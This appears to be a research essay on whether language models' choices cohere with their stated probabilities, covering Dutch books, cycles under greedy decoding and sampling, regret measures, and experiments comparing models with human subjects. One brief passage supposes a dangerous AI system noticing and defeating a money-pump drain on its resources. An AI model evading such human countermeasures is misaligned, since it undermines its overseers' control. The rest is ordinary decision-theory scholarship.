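Each row is a coherent view. When asked in one conversation how likely A is, a model with greedy decoding answers 30%, because no other answer has a probability above 0.3. When asked about B in another, it answers 40%. When asked about "A or B", it answers 30%, because the last two views both give that figure and together have probability 0.6. Suppose a ticket on an event pays 100 dollars if the event happens. At prices that match its answers, the model will buy a ticket on A for 30 dollars, buy one on B for 40 and sell one on "A or B" for 30, which leaves it 40 dollars down. It can't recover that money, because if A or B happens it wins 100 dollars and owes 100, and if neither happens no ticket pays.

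The argument about preferences has the same structure. Suppose a model ranks three options in the order A, B, C with probability 0.4, and in each of the orders B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A with probability 0.2. It then prefers A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with 0.6 and C to A with 0.6. Greedy decoding always picks the more probable answer, so the model's choices form a cycle every time. A bookmaker can start the model with A and charge it a small fee for each swap, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. Greedy decoding amounts to a majority vote among the model's rankings, and majority votes in elections can also produce a cycle when each voter has a consistent ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation about elections back to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century.

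Goldstein holds that sampling makes incoherence worse, but for probabilities this depends on when the bookmaker sees the prices. If the model samples each of the three prices separately, they fail to add up about 83% of the time. On average, though, it prices A at 21 dollars, B at 25 and "A or B" at 46, which is coherent. Goldstein gives the same figures for a rational person who holds the same three views and weighs them by their probabilities. A bookmaker who sees the prices before choosing which tickets to buy and sell makes about 20 dollars a round, but one who has to choose beforehand makes nothing on average. In this example, greedy decoding makes the incoherence systematic, while under sampling it is noise that averaging removes.

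Taking the majority of repeated draws makes cycles more common. With one independent draw per pair, 28% of triples form a cycle, slightly more than coin-flipping would produce. If the tester takes the majority of five draws for each pair, the rate rises to 35%, and with more draws it approaches 100%. The underlying choice probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which satisfy the mixture model but violate weak stochastic transitivity, so whether Goldstein's model counts as coherent depends on which standard the tester uses.

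His claim that a sampling model can fall into a cycle as soon as it gives some probability to two orders is too strong. If the orders are A, B, C and A, C, B, the model always puts A first, and no sequence of draws can form a cycle. (A trader could still collect fees by swapping B for C and back again.)

### Does the argument hold?

Goldstein's conclusion requires enough uncertainty that no single view has more than half the probability. Otherwise, greedy decoding follows the majority view on every question and the answers are coherent. He acknowledges this but argues that training pushes models away from such confidence, because the text they learn from is varied and developers penalise extreme predictions. That is plausible for a model that only imitates text, but less convincing for one further trained to give a single good answer.

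Experiments suggest that the spread is often small. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of various stock returns, with each question in a separate session at temperature 1. They ran the experiment five times, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of orders to repeated comparisons and found a single order for Gemma 4 31B on three of four tasks. The exception was judging which of two jokes is funnier. The preference cycles are therefore not guaranteed.

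GPT-OSS-120B's answers were steady but not coherent. Andrews and Sarkar could still construct Dutch books against it, and averaging five answers helped only a little. This was mostly because the model's fixed answers to related questions didn't fit together, which is a failure of semantic coherence, a property Goldstein assumes an ideal model has. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) had already predicted Dutch books for this reason, after ChatGPT failed to recognise that differently worded statements were equivalent. Real models therefore seem to be exploitable, but largely for a different reason from the one Goldstein describes.

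A model could be an exception to Goldstein's argument if it worked out the answer before giving it. It might list the three views in its reasoning, weigh them, and then almost always report 21%, 25% and 46%. Goldstein considers whether the network could do this weighing internally, and objects that training discourages it. But reasoning models can do it in text, where it is ordinary arithmetic. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) cites research in which models that used more reasoning tokens complied substantially better with the axioms. This is evidence against an obstacle built into next-word prediction itself, though it doesn't show that reasoning models are coherent.

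Goldstein's own main reservation is that coherence may not extend across conversations. He suggests that any coherent agent may belong to a single conversation and not to the model as a whole, because a model that can see its earlier answers about A and B can make its answer about "A or B" agree with them. This fits Andrews and Sarkar's finding that GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost vanished when they asked about all 14 events in one query. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein call instability across prompts potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They leave open whether each session is a separate agent or whether all sessions serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

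For an evaluator, whether a random choice counts as incoherent depends on who bears the losses. A firm that runs thousands of separate conversations on one budget can lose money to a trader who spreads bets across them, even if each conversation is consistent. Goldstein suggests that people might money-pump a dangerous AI system to drain its resources. I expect this to fail easily, because a log of past trades in the prompt would let the system notice the pattern.

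Goldstein argues that sampled answers are not noise around a preference. He contrasts a language model with an imaginary organism that maximises expected value 95% of the time and acts at random otherwise. "Maximisation plus noise" is the best explanation of the organism's behaviour, but he thinks a next-word predictor's behaviour is better explained by its token probabilities. The two explanations are compatible. Softmax sampling is a random utility model, so a language model whose logits rise with expected utility both follows its token probabilities and maximises with noise. Goldstein also argues that probabilities can't behave like expected values, because the probability of "A or B" is a sum and its expected value is an average. They are different quantities, but one can still be a function of the other, as when the softmax turned expected costs of 70 and 300 into probabilities of 0.91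 and 0.09. He mentions this possibility in a footnote, calling it "Boltzmann rational", but sets it aside.

Whether real logits behave this way is an empirical matter, and here Goldstein has some support. Chawla and colleagues tested whether independent noise around a single ranking could explain the cycles they observed, and rejected it for nearly every combination of model and task. (They call this hypothesis "random utility", a narrower use of the term than that of Wasson and colleagues, who include mixtures of orders.)

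### Measuring how much a chooser loses

The axioms alone don't show that a chooser who violates them can be exploited. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation, and that money-pump arguments are a separate defence of the axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) offers such a defence for each axiom. He answers the objections that a chooser could foresee the pump or stick to a plan, and argues that other versions of the pump work even against choosers with foresight.

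Even a successful Dutch book says little about the size of the problem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats Dutch books as a yes/no test, because doubling every stake doubles the loss. Andrews and Sarkar get a graded measure by capping the total stake at 1 and finding the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee:

$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's stated probability for event $i$, $b_i$ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The measure $\ell$ is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. It is also the smallest number such that changing each stated probability by at most that much can make them coherent. In Goldstein's example, $\ell$ is 0.133, a profit of 40 dollars on three 100-dollar tickets.

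Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A yes/no test would have treated these two models alike. But the measure covers only stated probabilities, and a model could report coherent probabilities and then choose actions without using them. For actions with known payoffs, regret provides a similarly graded measure.

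### Choosing a standard

The standards give different results for simple cases. The table compares the chooser with a fixed order and a 10% error rate, an indifferent chooser who flips a fair coin on every pair, and Goldstein's chooser with four orders.

| | Fixed order, 10% errors | Indifferent coin-flipper | Goldstein's chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomises only between ties | No | Yes | No |
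| Weak stochastic transitivity | Yes | Yes | No |
| One order, followed at least 90% of the time | Yes | No | No |
| Mixture of transitive orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cycles in independent draws | 9% | 25% | 28% |

A model that ignored the student's file and flipped a coin would do well on most rows. It would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model while losing 115 in expected value on every case, which is a reason not to rely on transitivity alone.

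The strict standard is the right test for deciding whether to trust a single answer, and regret measures how serious each departure from it is. Weak stochastic transitivity is the right test for taking a majority vote over many runs, because it shows whether the votes will form a ranking. The mixture model suits uses where variety is welcome, such as simulating a survey of people who disagree. Wasson and colleagues suggest that a model serving many users might reasonably draw on several moral rankings, while a high-stakes setting governed by a protocol may need one ranking and the 0.9 threshold. The perturbed utility maximiser is best for testing whether a model's actions follow its beliefs when the tester doesn't know what the model values.

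In the student's case the payoffs are known, so the tester can compare each action directly with the best response to the stated belief. The tester can then repeat the runs to measure how much of the regret a majority vote across them would remove.

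## Checking choices against the model's stated beliefs

When the tester supplies the payoffs, anyone can compute the best response to a stated belief, so the check consists of counting how often the model does something else. Yamin and colleagues, who wrote the student's case, used this procedure:

1. Describe the evidence and ask for the probability of the event, without mentioning actions or costs. Do this in several separate conversations (they used five) and average the answers to get a reference belief.
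2. Open a fresh conversation with the same evidence, add the actions and their payoffs, and ask for a probability and an action in one reply.
3. Work out the decision threshold from the payoffs, and from it the best response to the probability in that reply.
4. Count the replies in which the action differs from the best response.

If $p'_i$ is the probability in reply $i$, $d_i$ the action and $d^*(p'_i)$ the best response, the error rate over $N$ replies is

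$$\text{decision error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[d_i\neq d^*(p'_i)\right].$$

The prompt omits the threshold because a model given it would only have to compare two numbers. The tester should compute the threshold from the payoffs as printed, because rounding can change it.

With more than two actions, the tester computes the expected payoff of each and accepts any action with the highest payoff, including ties. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses this rule for models that play games. Those models often described in words several moves their opponent might make, and the scorer had to judge how to turn the words into weights. Asking the models for numbers avoids that judgement.

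### One conversation or two

The procedure collects the belief twice because a tester with only one number could not tell different mistakes apart. The table shows four possible results for the student, whose threshold is 0.091.

| Reference belief | Belief stated with the action | Action | Shift in belief | Action contradicts the belief beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | SUPPORT | 0 | No |
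| 0.30 | 0.30 | HOLD | 0 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | HOLD | 0.25 | No |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | SUPPORT | 0.25 | Yes |

A tester who checks actions only against the reference belief can't tell the two HOLD replies apart, although in one the model misapplied the costs and in the other it changed its estimate of the student. A model that states 0.05 and then recommends support would also pass this check, because its two mistakes cancel. If the tester instead used only the belief stated beside the action, they would miss the change in the estimate.

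Asking for the belief and the action in separate conversations also adds noise, because the model may write different reasoning before each one, as in the branching experiment by Smolin and Wilder.

A model asked for its belief and its action together may fit the belief to an action it already favours. Yamin and colleagues put the probability before the action in the reply, which helps when the model answers at once, but a model that reasons first may settle on an action long before it writes either. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks the probability of each of four actions during the reasoning. Before any reasoning, the action that the model eventually chose already had an average probability of 0.34, against 0.25 for a random guess. The chance that the most probable action changed between consecutive checkpoints fell from 13% in the first tenth of the reasoning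 to 2% in the last, and a substantial part of the reasoning came after the model had settled. The uncertainty in its reported beliefs fell only slightly around that point, from 0.392 to 0.336 bits (a fair coin has 1 bit). On this evidence, models may tailor their beliefs to their actions, but the effect looks small.

Asking for a belief can also change the action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' moves in repeated games with beliefs that the researchers read from inside the network. The models were much less likely to choose the best response when it was labeled "B" than when it was labeled "A". Writing the belief into the prompt made the choices more balanced and raised the rate of correct "B" choices. A test that asks for both a belief and a choice may therefore make a model look more coherent than it is in ordinary use, when nobody asks for a probability.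 Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found a similar effect in people, where asking for beliefs changed how some players behaved in a repeated game. A tester can check for this effect by rerunning the decision prompts without asking for a probability and comparing how often the model acts. Swapping the labels is also a sensible precaution.

### Results for six small models

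Yamin and colleagues took 10 records from each of 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and spam, and wrote them out as prose. They combined each of the 200 cases with five pairs of costs. The cost ratios ranged from 10:1 to 1:10, giving thresholds of 0.909, 0.833, 0.5, 0.167 and 0.091.

They also described each decision in eight ways that all imply the same threshold. These framings fall into four groups, shown here for a threshold of 1/11.

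| Group | Acting | Holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention or insurance | Pay 100 for certain | Lose 1,100 if the event happens |
| Bet or trading contract | Win 1,000 if the event happens, lose 100 if not | Neither win nor lose |
| Sure or uncertain payment | Receive 1,100 if the event happens, otherwise nothing | Receive 100 for certain |
| Ratio only | Right if the event happens | Right if it does not; a miss costs 10 times as much as a needless action |

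One of the two ratio framings compares the rewards for right decisions instead of the penalties for wrong ones. Running every combination twice gave 16,000 decision prompts for each prompting style. The models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

When models answered without reasoning, their choices contradicted their stated beliefs a quarter to half of the time, as noted earlier, and the rate was barely lower for the larger models. This is poor even for small models, since choosing by coin flip would produce a contradiction half the time. A model that ignored the costs and acted whenever it thought the event more likely than not would contradict its stated beliefs about 30% of the time, if those beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

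Step-by-step prompts greatly reduced errors in some of the models. With these prompts, the largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models erred on only 5% to 8% of decisions, while the other three still erred on 15% to 50%. The prompts told the models to work out the expected value of each option and pick the better one, so the low error rates show that a model can follow the rule when instructed, but not that it would use the rule unprompted. Fine-tuning on such cases reduced the errors further in most conditions. Yamin and colleagues note that earlier tests found frontier models fairly coherent, though imperfect.

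Changing the payoffs also changed the models' stated beliefs. When the models answered at once, the probability they stated with a decision differed from the reference belief by an average of 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what sampling noise would explain. With step-by-step prompts, including a version with a worked example, the range was 0.10 to 0.27, so reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift. A shift of 0.20 could change the stated chance that the student drops out from 0.30 to 0.10, where support is barely worthwhile, or to 0.50. Nothing in the prompt justifies either change, since the student's record stays the same.

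Stronger models seem less sensitive to framing. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decisions as a target probability, as a pair of error costs and as a bet. For each framing they fitted a curve for the probability of acting,

$$P(\text{act})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,\ell)}},$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds of the model's belief. The fitted threshold is the belief at which the model acts half the time, where $\ell=-a/b$. It should match the threshold implied by the prompt, whatever the framing. Differences between framings showed up in some models but were largely absent in the strongest ones. This method has the advantage that, for a single-token choice, a higher temperature divides $a$ and $b$ by the same number. The curve gets flatter but the threshold stays where it was, so noise alone won't look like a misread payoff.

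### The sampling-noise floor

Some shift in belief would appear even if the payoffs had no effect. A model that receives the same prompt twice at temperature 0.7 often reports two different numbers, and the average absolute difference is positive because differences in opposite directions don't cancel. Yamin and colleagues calculate the average difference that sampling alone would produce and call it the sampling-noise floor.

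Let $\sigma_C$ be the standard deviation of the belief stated with a decision when the same prompt is repeated, and $\sigma_A$ the standard deviation of a single answer to the reference prompt. The reference belief is the mean of five answers, so its variance is $\sigma_A^2/5$. The samples are independent, so the variances add. If the payoffs have no effect, the difference $D$ between the two beliefs has a mean of zero and a variance of

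$$s^2=\sigma_C^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}.$$

Treating $D$ as normally distributed, its average absolute value is

$$E|D| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2s^2}\,dx = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}},$$

which gives

$$\text{floor}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_C$ is 0.06 and $\sigma_A$ is 0.05. Then $s^2$ is 0.0036 + 0.0005 = 0.0041, $s$ is 0.064, and the floor is about 0.051. If the tester observes an average shift of 0.20, the excess over the floor is

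$$\sqrt{0.20^2-0.051^2}\approx 0.193.$$

The calculation subtracts squares because the squared sizes of independent sources of variation add together. Plain subtraction would give 0.149 and understate the effect of the payoffs. When the observed shift is below the floor, the formula sets the excess to zero.

The correction is exact only if the true shifts are normally distributed around zero. If the payoffs moved every belief by the same 0.05, the spreads above would produce an average difference of about 0.066 and an excess of 0.042, slightly below the true shift. Yamin and colleagues therefore treat the floor as a reference point and don't claim that subtracting it recovers the true shift.

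The spread estimates come from comparing pairs of runs on the same prompt. For normally distributed answers, the average gap between two runs is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so a standard deviation of 0.06 gives an average gap of 0.068. The normal assumption is rough here because models that answer immediately tend to give round numbers, and the two answers were identical in about half of the pairs.

A tester can lower the floor by averaging more answers. In the example, averaging five decision-time beliefs instead of using one would lower it from 0.051 to 0.028. But the floor only covers sampling noise. Some of the measured shift may come from differences between the prompts, since the decision prompt is longer than the reference prompt and requires two answers instead of one. A tester could check this with a third prompt that names the actions but leaves out the payoffs.

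### Separating wrong habits from stray draws

A model that always followed its stated belief would have a decision-error rate of zero at any temperature, even if the belief changed from run to run, because the tester compares each action with the belief stated in the same reply. A rate above zero could come from a systematic error in how the model acts on its belief, from random sampling of the action, or from both, and the rate alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

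Repeated runs do. Imagine 100 cases in which the stated belief is steady. In 80 of them the model contradicts its belief with probability 0.2, and in the other 20 with probability 0.9. The expected error rate on a single pass is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 34%. A majority vote over many runs gives the right action in the 80 cases and the wrong one in the 20, for an error rate of 20%. The remainder comes from stray draws, which add 16 percentage points where the usual action is right and remove 2 where it is wrong:

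$$34\% = 20\% + 16\% - 2\%.$$

A different model that contradicted its belief with probability 0.34 in every case would have the same error rate on a single pass, but a majority vote would remove all of its errors.

A small sample of runs can produce a wrong majority by chance. With five runs per case, the model with a uniform error probability of 0.34 would appear to be systematically wrong in 22% of cases. With 25 runs, the figure falls to about 5%.

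Even two runs per case help distinguish the two models. If $e$ is the probability of a contradiction in a case, the chance that both runs contradict the belief is $e^2$. This averages 19% across cases for the model with 20 bad cases and 12% for the model with the same $e$ in every case. Yamin and colleagues ran each decision prompt twice but pooled the runs into a single rate, so their range of a quarter to a half may include much noise.

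The model's stated belief is sometimes above the threshold in one run and below it in another. The right action then differs between runs too, so a majority vote over actions is not very informative. These cases are better reported separately, by counting the replies in which the action contradicts the belief stated in that same reply.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Sometimes the actions vary so little that noise can't be the explanation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models a set of exam questions and let them answer or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points and abstaining scored 0. A model with confidence $c$ in its answer should give it when

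$$c-(1-c)\lambda\ge 0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, answered nearly every question whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty either, and explicitly telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. If a model answers on nearly every run, taking a majority vote across runs would change few of its decisions, so the contradictions at high penalties must be mostly systematic. They may reflect a habit of always answering exam questions more than a general inability to weigh penalties. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

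The same experiment illustrates why a count of mismatches needs a measure of regret beside it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, GPT-4.1 mini followed the rule on 15% of questions and GPT-5 nano on 19%, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues also divided the regret of each decision by $1+\lambda$, which gives the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold whenever the decision is wrong. The average over all questions was 0.059 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.368 for GPT-5 nano. GPT-4.1 mini tended to report a confidence just short of the threshold, while GPT-5 nano often reported one far below it and answered anyway. (GPT-4.1 mini was also wildly overconfident, but that is a fault in its beliefs.)

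### Betting against one's own forecast

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in line with their forecasts. Suppose a market prices Yes at $m$ and a bettor believes Yes has probability $p$. Yes is the better bet if $p$ exceeds $m$, and No is better if $p$ is below $m$. Someone who gives Yes a 60% chance should therefore bet on No if the market prices Yes at 80%, even though they think Yes is more likely. A bettor whose utility is linear in money should stake everything on the better side. One with logarithmic utility should follow the Kelly rule, staking a fraction $(p-m)/(1-m)$ of the available money on Yes when $p$ exceeds $m$.

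The researchers began with a fair coin to make sure the models could do the task. With heads priced at 0.25 and 100 dollars to spend, the right stake is 100 dollars under linear utility and 33.33 under logarithmic utility. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no errors. GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B always chose the right side but sometimes the wrong amount, and only Gemma 2 9B sometimes chose the wrong side. (The prompt for logarithmic utility includes a faulty example. It recommends staking 13.30 dollars on No at a belief of 0.15 and a price of 0.25, where the Kelly rule gives 40.)

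They then used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, chosen because they opened after the models' training data ended. They asked the model for each forecast on its own, and in a separate conversation showed it the market odds and asked it to bet. Under every condition, each model bet on the side its forecast favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models were inconsistent on most questions. Under logarithmic utility, most models' stakes were further from the optimum than a stake of zero would have been.

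Random slips in the bets can't account for much of the mismatch between bets and forecasts. If the reported correlation is read as a rate of agreement, each model's bets under linear and logarithmic utility were on the same side around 90% of the time. If a model had a usual side for each question and departed from it independently with probability $e$, its two bets would agree with probability $e^2+(1-e)^2$, which equals 0.9 when $e$ is about 0.05. That slip rate of about 5% is well below the observed mismatch, which was at least 21%.

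It is less clear that the models failed to act on their beliefs. The betting prompt required the models to form their own probability estimate before comparing it with the market, and that estimate may have differed from their earlier forecast. Seeing the odds is a fair reason to update, but doesn't by itself explain a bet on the wrong side. A forecaster at 0.60 who sees a market at 0.45 and moves to, say, 0.52 should still bet on Yes. A forecaster who fully adopts the market's figure has no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt required a bet. The only worked example in the printed prompt also bets on Yes, and a model that copied it would bet consistently regardless of its forecast. Recording a probability with each bet, as Yamin and colleagues did with their decisions, would have shown how much of the gap came from changed estimates.

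Two further experiments had no stated payoffs, so Pal and colleagues tested only whether behaviour moved in the right direction as confidence changed. In the first, models answering trivia questions could call a search tool they were told was reliable. A coherent model should search more when its confidence is low. On a scale where +1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation, most models were only moderately consistent, and Mistral's stated confidence had almost no relation to its searches. In the second, a user told the model its answer was wrong. GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.84 for defending the answers they were surer of, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

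Good calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, did not predict consistency. Across the experiments, a model's consistency had an average correlation of 0.17 with its calibration and 0.51 with its performance on the task. These figures are imprecise because they cover only seven models, and those models are now old. Still, a model can make good forecasts and fail to act on them, so its actions have to be checked even if its calibration score is good.

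### How often people follow their own beliefs

People are inconsistent in similar tests. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had pairs of students play a game 60 times in which each chose Green or Red. Before every move, the players wrote down how likely they thought the opponent was to choose each colour, and a scoring rule paid them most, on average, for reporting what they really believed. For one of the two players the payoffs were:

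| | Opponent chooses Green | Opponent chooses Red |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Green | 6 | 3 |
| Choose Red | 3 | 5 |

If the opponent chooses Green with probability $q$, Green is worth $3+3q$ and Red is worth $5-2q$, so Green is the best response once $q$ reaches 0.4. Players chose the best response to their own stated belief almost 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. A player who believed $q$ was 0.5 lost only half an expected point, or 2.5 cents, by choosing Red. Unlike Rutström and Wilcox, Nyarko and Schotter saw little sign that asking for beliefs changed how people played.

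Later studies mostly found lower rates. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli) lists seven experiments, including this one, with rates from 52% to 89%. The lowest rate comes from *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), which used 14 games with three options each, so random choice would give about 33%. The rate rose to 59% when players stated their beliefs before acting. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker concluded that people see a game differently when they predict their opponent's move than when they choose their own, and that they think more strategically when predicting.

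The small models in Yamin and colleagues' test followed their stated beliefs 50% to 75% of the time when they answered immediately. People did so 57% to 89% of the time in the two-option games that Wolff and Folli list. The comparison is loose because people had to predict an opponent, while the models had to judge a written record. With step-by-step prompts, the three best models reached 92% to 95%, higher than any of the human rates, but the prompt told them how to calculate the answer.

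Wolff and Folli argue that people contradict themselves partly because they are unsure what they believe. Asked about a football match, someone might say 60% now and 33% on the way home, without having learned anything new. In their model, a person holds a spread of possible beliefs and draws one from it each time a belief is needed. If a draw falls on the wrong side of the threshold with probability $\varepsilon$, the action matches the stated belief when both draws are right or both are wrong:

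$$P(\text{match})=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2.$$

A match rate of 75% then requires an $\varepsilon$ of only about 0.15, because the noise enters twice.

Wolff and Folli asked 55 people to choose one of four boxes and offered 7 euros for avoiding the box that an earlier participant had picked. When a stated belief had a single best response, people chose it 68% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Showing them more of the earlier participants' choices had no overall effect. The information seemed to help when it fitted what people already believed, and it reduced consistency when it appeared to contradict them, as one would expect if conflicting evidence spreads their beliefs across the boxes. In a second experiment, 58 people stated their beliefs twice, seven seconds apart, in each of six rounds. Of these, 30 named a different box as least likely the second time in at least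 half of the rounds. Friedman and Ward (2025), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, also asked for the same beliefs repeatedly and estimated that noise in beliefs mattered as much as noise in actions.

Uncertain beliefs can't fully explain why people fail to best respond, since some of Wolff and Folli's participants still failed to do so after seeing every earlier choice. For language models, how much uncertain beliefs explain depends on how the tester asks for the belief and the action. Suppose a model's belief about the student varies between conversations with a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.05. About 28% of draws fall below the threshold of 0.091, so a belief from one conversation and an action from another would disagree 40% of the time, even if the model applied the costs perfectly in both. When the model states its belief and then acts in the same reply,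 the stated number is available to it, so a contradiction means that the model did not use that number correctly.

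## Testing coherence when the model's utilities are unknown

The student's case specifies how bad each kind of error would be, so a tester can compute the right action for any stated belief. Most real requests leave this information out. For example, someone who describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis rarely mentions how much worse a missed illness would be than a false alarm. If the model diagnoses a disease after stating a probability of 0.30, it may have ignored its own belief, or it may treat a missed illness as much worse than a false alarm.

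In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues show that some patterns of choice contradict a model's stated beliefs whatever its utilities are. They derive two conditions that every perturbed utility maximiser (a chooser that maximises expected utility minus a penalty on its action probabilities) must satisfy. Checking these conditions requires many cases with known outcomes. For each case, the tester asks the model for a probability in one conversation and an action in another.

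### Actions that reveal more than the stated belief

Under the first condition, the action must carry no information about the outcome beyond that in the stated belief. Suppose a model states a 0.30 probability of dropping out for each of 200 students, of whom 60 later drop out. It recommends support for 54 of those 60, but for only 70 of the 140 who stay. Then 44% of the supported students dropped out, compared with 8% of the others. The model's recommendations therefore reflect information in the students' files that its stated probabilities leave out.

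Unusual costs can't explain this pattern. The utility depends only on the action and the outcome, so the evidence $x$ affects the choice only through the belief $B$. Write $\theta$ for the outcome and $q_a(B)$ for the probability of choosing action $a$ at belief $B$. Then $\Pr(a\mid x,\theta)=q_a(B)$ in every case, and averaging over the cases that share a belief and an outcome gives

$$\Pr(a\mid B,\theta)=q_a(B)=\Pr(a\mid B).$$

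A model that put more weight on preventing dropouts would support more of the 200 students, but at the same rate among those who leave and those who stay. Yamin and colleagues prove that the condition also holds for choosers who overweight losses or distort probabilities, as prospect theory (a standard account of how people handle risk) describes. Risk aversion therefore can't explain a model's failure to meet the condition.

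The test does not require accurate beliefs. A model that states a 0.02 probability of dropping out for students who drop out 30% of the time still passes if its actions predict which of those students drop out no better than its stated probabilities do.

However, sampling noise in the stated belief can cause a failure. Suppose the model states a belief of 0.30 for a group of students, but usually says 0.20 for half of them and 0.40 for the other half. If those usual beliefs are accurate, and the model supports 60% of the first half and 90% of the second, then 32% of the supported students drop out, compared with 24% of the unsupported students. The action carries extra information only because a single report is a noisy measure of the underlying belief. Averaging several reports for each case before running the test would shrink this effect.

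### Choices that move with belief

The second condition is that choice probabilities must shift in a consistent direction as the belief rises. Take two beliefs $p<p'$ that an event will happen, and let $q$ and $q'$ be the lists of action probabilities that the chooser uses at each. Let $v(p)$ be the list of expected utilities at $p$, and $C$ the penalty. Since $q$ is the best list at $p$ and $q'$ the best at $p'$,

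$$q\cdot v(p)-C(q)\ \ge\ q'\cdot v(p)-C(q'),$$
$$q'\cdot v(p')-C(q')\ \ge\ q\cdot v(p')-C(q).$$

Adding the two lines cancels the penalties and leaves

$$(q'-q)\cdot\big(v(p')-v(p)\big)\ge 0.$$

The expected utility of action $a$ is $u(a,0)+p\,d_a$, where $d_a=u(a,1)-u(a,0)$ measures how much better the action turns out when the event happens than when it doesn't. So $v(p')-v(p)$ equals $(p'-p)\,d$, and the condition becomes

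$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a\ \le\ \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a .$$

As the belief rises, the model must shift probability towards actions that have higher utility when the event happens than when it doesn't. With the adviser's costs, $d$ is 100 for support and −1,000 for holding back, so the probability of support must not fall as the belief in a dropout rises. If the penalty is strictly convex, the inequality is strict whenever the two lists differ.

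With three or more actions, the tester doesn't know the values of $d$ and has to search for some that work. The table gives invented action shares for a model that can diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer.

| Stated belief | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If ruling out scores 0, diagnosing scores 1 and deferring scores $s$, somewhere in between, the average score is $0.2s$ in the first row, $0.1+0.7s$ in the second and $0.6+0.3s$ in the third. It rises by $0.1+0.5s$ and then by $0.5-0.4s$. The smaller rise is largest when $s$ is about 0.44, where both are about 0.32. Yamin and colleagues run the same search by linear programming over five equal-sized groups of beliefs, trying every pair of actions for the scores 0 and 1, and call the result the signed margin. If the margin is positive, some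 set of utilities makes the score rise at every step where the choices change; if it is negative, every set of utilities makes the score fall at least once.

If the utilities are left free, a model would pass even if it supported students less often as its estimate of their dropout risk rose, because some set of utilities fits that behavior. A tester should therefore look at the fitted scores as well as the margin.

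### Why the two conditions are enough

Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse. If a model's data satisfy both conditions, some perturbed utility maximiser who truly holds the stated beliefs would produce the same data.

The proof builds that chooser, and with two actions the construction is short. Let $\Delta(p)$ be the expected-utility advantage of acting. A chooser who acts with probability $q$ gets $q\,\Delta(p)-C(q)$, which is greatest where the slope of the penalty equals the advantage:

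$$C'(q)=\Delta(p).$$

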